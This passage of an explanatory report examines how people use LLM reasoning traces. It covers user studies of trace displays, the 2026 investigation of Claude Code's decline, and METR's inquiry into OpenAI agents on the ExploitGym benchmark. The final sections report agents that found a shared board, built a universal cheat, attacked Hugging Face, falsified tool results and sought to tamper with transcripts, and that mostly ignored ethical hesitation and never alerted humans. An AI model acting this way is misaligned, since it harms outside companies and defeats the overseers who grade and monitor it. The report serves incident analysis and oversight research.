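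Readers also need to know which steps the answer depends on, since a mistake in an abandoned attempt may not matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people recruited through class announcements to pick the step that led most directly to the answer and a step that gave important support. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most direct step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step, depending on how GPT-5 had laid out its reasoning.

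These traces had about four steps each. Lim and colleagues measured agreement because they had no clear way to define the correct choice, so we don't know how often people were right. But when readers choose different steps, they can't all have found the most important one. The task would probably be even harder with the much longer traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled.

### Better displays

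If traces are too long and disorganised for most readers, a better layout might help. Studies of new layouts mostly find that people like them, but provide much less evidence on whether they help people judge answers.

Lim and colleagues compared six layouts. They used only short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six layouts. They planted one error in some of the traces and asked participants to find it. Each participant saw the same problem in every layout.

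| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms in correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no working | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

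The most popular layout, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors, and plain text was the best. The difference in errors found is large, but the difference in false alarms is uncertain. With 50 participants and half the traces correct, 7.7% and 19.2% probably mean two and five false alarms. The results also don't show that structure in general makes errors harder to find, because people found 90.5% of them when GPT-5 had split the task into smaller problems.

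Participants could compare several versions of the same solution, some correct and some not, which someone using a chatbot can't do. The traces were also much shorter than those a reasoning model produces on a hard problem, and plain text may do far worse with those longer traces. Finding an error in a trace is also a different task from deciding whether to accept an answer.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a more ambitious design. The model writes each step so that a reader can check it without remembering the rest, and labels the step's goal, premises and result. Clicking on a statement highlights the earlier ones it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can write a correction at that step, and the model continues from there.

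Schröppel tested the new display by giving 80 people four school mathematics problems with solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong. About half the people saw the solutions in the new display, and the rest saw them as ordinary step-by-step text.

| Measure | New display | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
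| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% (13 people) | 60% (24 people) |

People rated the new display significantly higher for ease of use and usefulness, but they didn't judge the answers any better. They were somewhat less accurate and less successful at correcting mistakes, though neither difference was statistically significant. The last row counts only people who recognised at least one of the two wrong answers. That was 13 of 37 with the new display and 24 of 43 with ordinary text, which suggests that the display may have made mistakes harder to spot. One likely reason is that the solutions were about three times as long, because self-contained steps repeat a lot of context.

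The sample was also somewhat unusual because Schröppel excluded 42 of the 122 people recruited, some for failing attention checks and others for repeatedly copying text from the problems or answers. Copying can be a sign of cheating, but a sensible person might also paste a calculation into another program to check it. Schröppel does cite work by Schelhorn and colleagues (2025) on AI assistants for data analysis as evidence that showing reasoning can improve how people work with AI.

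ReTrace, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, turns a long trace into an interactive diagram. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort DeepSeek-R1's text into four phases, from defining the problem to stating the answer, and to summarise each one. Readers can view the phases as nested boxes or on a timeline, and click through to the original text. In a study of the tool, 18 people used both diagrams and the raw text for three problems on reading comprehension, arithmetic and logic. Felder, Miller and colleagues (*RETRACE*, 2025) report that people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort when they used the diagrams than when they read the raw text.

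This is encouraging for anyone who has to read many traces. But each display's results come from the same 18 people, and the problems were modest. The tool's demonstration, for example, uses a sum about how much more money a girl needs for a wallet. The study measured how well people understood what the trace contains, and Felder and colleagues caution that ReTrace doesn't show whether the trace accurately describes the model's computation. Readers also rely on another model's summaries, although they can check these against the original.

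ReasonDiag, which Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the hiring experiment) present in *When the Chain Breaks*, goes further and looks for errors. It splits a trace into sentences, works out which ones depend on which, and checks factual claims by searching the web. For logical steps, it translates the sentences into formulas and has a program test whether the conclusion follows. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that rely on them.

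On 13 traces the researchers had annotated by hand, the detector found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. The researchers chose this balance because a reader can dismiss a false warning fairly quickly but would have to read the whole trace to find an error the detector missed. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer of the errors (66%) but also gave fewer false warnings (43% of the sentences it marked were wrong).

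Sixteen people, most of them students or researchers outside AI, used ReasonDiag on two difficult cases and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. These ratings don't show that it works better than plain text, because nobody did the same tasks without it. Both cases contained errors, so a participant who assumed the model was wrong would have been right each time.

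One case does show what a careful reader can learn from a raw trace. When asked about a baseball player's statistics in 1977, DeepSeek-R1 recalled some figures and described them as uncertain. Later steps treated these figures as established, although the model had found no new evidence. A participant followed the connections backwards and found where the trace had stopped describing the figures as uncertain.

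### What these studies miss about expert readers

The participants in these experiments judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, while the developers who protested on Google's forum read traces to improve their own prompts. For those developers, a trace is useful if it helps them write a better next prompt, even if it never helps them judge the current answer. None of these experiments measured this benefit. Schröppel came closest by letting people correct a wrong step, but the problems were school mathematics and the model was new to them.

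Regular users also have more chances to learn. A developer who reads traces every day finds out which signs of trouble matter for a particular model by seeing whether the program works. The participants in the hiring experiment made 40 decisions without being told which were right. The researchers point out that experts may be harder to persuade because they have more confidence in their own knowledge, but may also be more easily persuaded by reasoning in the language of their field.

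Before designing ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. Some started with the model's plan, some looked for important assumptions and results, and some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. They complained that traces were too long and that corrections and changes of direction made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. Some checked claims by searching the web. These habits seem sensible, and reading the plan first fits the finding that plans often determine the outcome. But the survey relied on nine people's own accounts and didn't test whether these habits improve their results.

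An experiment on this would be fairly easy to run with an open-weight model. Researchers could ask experienced developers to repair a set of failing prompts, and randomly assign each developer to see the raw trace, a summary or only the answer. They would measure how many repaired prompts work on new cases and how long the repairs took. Comparing the raw trace with the summary would be especially useful, because it would show how much developers lose when a provider withholds the raw text.

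## Investigations of deployed systems: Claude Code and the Hugging Face attack

People investigating why a deployed system misbehaved have only the records it left, and usually several possible causes to consider. In 2026 two groups tried to explain a model's behavior from records of its reasoning. Users of Claude Code wanted to know why the tool had got worse, though it no longer showed them its thinking. Outside investigators read the raw traces of more than a thousand OpenAI agents to learn why the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

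### Estimating the length of hidden thinking

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, posted a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub, where its users report bugs. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had noticed a decline. The blog ai-suka (2026) identifies the post as issue 42796. The complaint's figures also appear, with the method behind them, in a document by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. According to its opening note, Claude produced the analysis from Ben Vanik's own logs. So the measurements seem to come from one very heavy user, and the model that analyzed them was the one the complaint was about.

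The logs covered 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. They contained 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls, which are a model's requests to read or edit a file or run a command. Claude Code phased out saving readable thinking between 5 and 12 March, so 10,725 of the blocks held only a signature.

The signature is the encrypted thinking itself, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* confirms, and encryption usually doesn't hide how long a text is, so more thinking makes a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The published figures imply a simple conversion, with both lengths in characters:

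$$\text{estimated thinking} \approx 0.378 \times \text{signature length}$$

By this estimate, the median thinking block shrank from about 2,200 characters up to 8 February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The median was about 600 after the text had disappeared completely.

The model's behaviour changed over the same weeks:

| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
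|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections in the output, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The signature is a reasonable way to compare the length of the model's thinking from month to month. The readable text was a summary, so the raw traces were presumably longer than these estimates, but the comparison still holds if the summariser and the signature format stayed the same. Even with a strong correlation, estimates for single blocks can be far off, though such errors matter less for a median over thousands of blocks. The method can't recover anything about what the model was thinking.

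### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the text changed only the display and did not affect how much the model thought. Someone analyzing stored sessions might therefore see no reasoning text and wrongly conclude that the model had not been thinking.

That objection doesn't apply to the signature estimate, which Vanik's analysis used because the text was missing. Cherny seems to have accepted that thinking had become shorter, since he named two changes that could explain it. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. In early March, Claude Code's default effort dropped from high to medium.

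Anthropic published a fuller account on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes: the lower default effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning and an instruction to be brief. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were about real problems, and that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

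The dates show how much of the decline in Vanik's logs each change could explain.

| Change | In force | Part of the logs it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default | From 9 February | Nearly all |
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | The last four weeks |
| Bug deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The last week |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | None |

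Anthropic had lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users noticed the difference, and most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company now says the change was the wrong tradeoff.

The instruction to be brief limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Afterwards, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one evaluation among many could be partly chance, though it appeared in both models. If the drop is real, the short remarks a model writes between actions may help it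 in some of the ways a reasoning trace does, since the model can read them later. Anthropic did not test that explanation.

None of the three changes in the postmortem explains the February drop in Vanik's estimates, which was the largest. Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate, and Cherny later found some evidence that it was causing errors. A user had sent him five sessions with bad results. The company's records showed high effort on every request, but the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. It had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while his colleagues investigated.

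This is better evidence than a comparison between months, because the good and bad turns came from the same sessions. But the user picked these sessions because they went wrong, and nobody counted the turns on which the model skipped thinking and was right, as it should be on easy requests. The user who sent the sessions turned adaptive thinking off and immediately reported similar failures. Another user said turning it off made a huge difference.

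### What the logs could establish

Vanik's analysis was right that thinking had become much shorter before the text disappeared, but it gave too much weight to the disappearance. Its summary says that the rollout of hidden thinking "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, because more than half of the blocks were hidden by 8 March, the day users reported the decline. But the medium default had arrived four days earlier, and with two changes in one week, matching dates can't show which of them mattered.

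The analysis's own figures are evidence against hidden thinking as the cause. The median estimated length of thinking in sessions up to 7 March was 553 characters during American working hours and 607 in the evening and at night, compared with 589 and 485 in later sessions. Thinking was therefore about as long after the text disappeared as in most of the sessions before. The much higher baseline must come from relatively few blocks in the first ten days.

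A second weakness of that baseline is that it ends on 8 February, the day before the date Cherny gives for Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking, so the comparison is probably also between two models. Vanik's way of working was changing too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time and made 1,498 API requests, while in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects and made 119,341. About a quarter of the March requests came from agents that other agents had started. Even with the same model, one closely watched agent may read more or less before each edit than many unattended ones do. The first column of the behaviour table also covers only about 1,160 edits, against nearly 15,000 in the last, and Claude deleted most of the January logs.

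Some of the more striking figures are unreliable. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point", and it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to the decline, so the absence of earlier cases may only mean that the script wasn't running. The category counts for those 173 cases add up to 149, and the daily counts add up to 176.

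The analysis also argues that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to demand. Before the text disappeared, the median signature in the highest hour of the day was 2.6 times the median in the lowest hour. Afterwards it was 8.8 times, but that ratio depends on the 1 a.m. hour, which has only 13 blocks. Excluding the two hours with 50 blocks or fewer brings the later ratio back to 2.6.

Readable thinking would have helped with some of this. In a short block, the model might have written that the change was trivial, that it had already seen the file, or that it was skipping a check to save time. Each would point to a different fault, but the signature is the same length in all three cases. From late March, text that showed confusion about the model's own earlier edits might have pointed to the deletion bug.

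It is less clear that Vanik's analysis would have used the text. Most of the drop came in February, when the logs still held readable summaries, and Vanik measured only their length. Users could also have restored the summaries with a setting that Cherny mentioned. The causes Anthropic eventually identified were a default setting, a faulty instruction to the API and a line in a prompt. There is no reason to expect a model to write about its effort setting while it fixes a program. Users would have learned more about March from a dated list of changes to Claude Code than from any number of traces. Vanik makes a similarly modest request in the document, for a count of thinking tokens even where the text is hidden.

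### A bug that deleted the model's reasons

The deletion bug is the part of this episode most relevant to why extended thinking works. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier thinking back with each request. On 26 March, Anthropic began to clear old thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. It meant to do this once per session, but because of a mistake, once a session had been idle, Claude Code deleted all but the most recent block of thinking on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was working on a task, the model lost its reasoning from that task too.

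The model could still see the conversation and the record of its actions, but not the reasons for them. Suppose it had left an oddly named function alone because another program depended on the name. Ten minutes later, it would see the odd name but no reason to keep it, and might rename it. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools, as one would expect from a model that couldn't see its earlier reasons.

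The bug was an accidental version of the experiments in which researchers remove part of a trace, but on a closed model doing real work. It suggests that Claude uses its earlier reasoning as working notes over many turns, and can't reliably reconstruct that reasoning from the code and its own actions. This fits Levy and colleagues' description of a trace as stored state. Choi and colleagues deleted selected passages within a single problem, and found that models could do slightly better at mathematics without much of the trace. The Claude Code bug, by contrast, deleted nearly all the earlier reasoning, in jobs where an early decision could matter hours later.

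The evidence has obvious gaps. Anthropic describes the symptoms but doesn't measure how much worse the affected sessions were. Many of the same users were also on medium effort until 7 April. Performance may have dropped partly because the model rarely processes long tasks with the reasoning removed, just as editing traces can impair models' performance in experiments. Anthropic could settle much of this by replaying the same sessions with and without the deletion.

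Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displays thinking. Anthropic says this suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had, but it doesn't explain why the change had that effect. Being unable to read the thinking apparently wasn't the reason staff missed the bug. Still, the display change seems to have altered what happened to the model's reasoning or how the damage appeared, which is a reason to test such changes as carefully as any others.

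Each deletion also forced the servers to reprocess much of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. This gave users a clue that Anthropic's staff may not have had.

### Developers who steer by the trace

Several developers in the discussion under Cherny's reply had used Claude's thinking to correct their prompts, much as those on Google's forum had done with Gemini's. One would stop Claude when its thinking went in the wrong direction, but said he found the text more useful afterwards, for working out what had gone wrong before he rolled back and tried again. Another used programs to search the thinking for words such as "pragmatic", which he took as a sign of a shortcut, and to interrupt the model with an order to do the job properly.

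Others in the thread had seen Claude act in ways that didn't match its thinking. One had often watched it write confused, irrelevant thoughts and then do the right thing. Words treated as warning signs can also appear when Claude has done nothing wrong. The programs that watched for "pragmatic" also stepped in whenever Claude blamed a "pre-existing issue", on the assumption that Claude had always caused the problem itself. Another user replied that some of his projects did have old faults and that Claude had identified them correctly.

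In a later thread, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, one contributor refuses to use models with hidden reasoning, partly because customers can't tell whether they're paying for reasoning that makes no progress.

These are only anecdotes, but they describe a use for visible thinking that works even when the thinking is often unfaithful. A developer who concludes from the thinking that the model misread an instruction can reword it and see whether the next attempt is better. If the thinking was misleading, the new prompt fails and the developer has lost a few minutes. The developers were reading summaries of the thinking, so a summary is evidently enough for some of this work.

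### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

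Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August to find out how the agents had behaved and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long.

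On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action that had sent the message in 93 cases and the responsible agent in six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

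Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to their tasks, which would be the more obvious motive. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons the agents gave, allowing several per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
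|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts don't separate the two main explanations, since nearly all the agents had both motives. The conclusion rests more on a second classification, in which the model picked one primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another's records to see how the scorer had treated them. They didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

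The order of events supports the same conclusion without relying on those labels. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, more than two days before the main attack. With the cheat, they no longer needed anyone else's answers to produce a flag. They did not trust it, because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

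This behaviour would be very hard to understand from a record of actions alone, which would show agents that already held the flags breaking into another company's systems. The mistaken belief that connects these two facts appears plainly in many agents' reasoning traces and in their messages to one another. At least one agent's conduct also matched its stated aim. This agent, a leading coordinator, aimed to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It sent others to look for one and seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of budget.

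Investigators also learned things from the traces that a log of actions could not have shown. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none went on to do it. Without the reasoning, the investigators could not have distinguished these agents from those that never considered it.

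### How sure METR could be

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, mainly because a model did most of the reading. The three of them couldn't get through more than a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of the model's analyses missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and did not describe one agent's plainly deceptive act as deceptive.

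About 5% of the agents in the attack themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Results also depended on how they worded the question. With a strict classifier, they counted at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. With looser versions, they counted around 50%. The figure for motives could also depend on wording, so "about 60%" is probably best read as more than half, assuming the classifier's threshold was sensible.

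Some of the agents falsified tool call results in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler tampering. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look at it, and a search found no attempts to do so. The reasoning traces may therefore have been more trustworthy than the rest of the transcripts, unlike in faithfulness studies, where researchers know what the model did and question whether its written reasoning is accurate.

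There are also reasons to think these traces were informative about motive. METR's earlier tests had shown that models rarely hide reasoning they need to write down, and an operation that lasted days and involved hundreds of agents needed a lot of written reasoning. But the traces can't explain everything that shaped the agents' choices. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's orders so readily. That training could have influenced the agents even if they never mentioned it or knew about it.

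OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the traces. Their private report had included more than 100, so readers see many of the others only in paraphrase. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that, while negotiating the text, they were aware of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for such terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

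### Access, question and reliability

| | Vanik's analysis | Anthropic's postmortem | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did Claude Code get worse? | Why did Claude Code get worse? | Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? |
| Records of reasoning | Summaries until March, then only signatures | The company's own records | Raw traces from about 1,300 transcripts |
| Other records | Tool calls and the user's prompts | Code, settings, evaluations and user reports | Messages between agents, interviews with nine researchers |
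| Ability to test a cause | None over Anthropic's changes | Could undo each change and measure again | Could not run the main model |
| Main weakness | Several things changed at once | No outside check, and February left unexplained | An AI did most of the reading |

The amount of readable reasoning doesn't by itself explain why some of these answers are more reliable than others. Anthropic's answer is the most reliable on the faults it names, because its engineers could find and correct the faulty code and test the effect of removing a line from a prompt. Nothing in the postmortem indicates that they needed to read a trace. Vanik could see that something had changed, and roughly when, but couldn't separate the causes.

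METR, by contrast, asked what the agents were trying to do. The investigators could not learn this from a settings file, and the same search through private data could serve either of two aims. The raw text was close to indispensable, because a summary might easily have reduced the agents' odd theory about the scorer to "looking for a way to pass the task". The investigators could also use the messages between agents to compare what an agent wrote for itself with what it told others, which a single user with a single assistant cannot do.

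METR could not experiment on the agents. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so nobody could rerun an agent from the middle of its trace, tell it how the scorer really worked and see whether it still joined in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts in future cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Running the models would let them test whether the reasons in a trace caused the agents' behaviour, and analysing the training data might show where the agents' willingness to join in came from.
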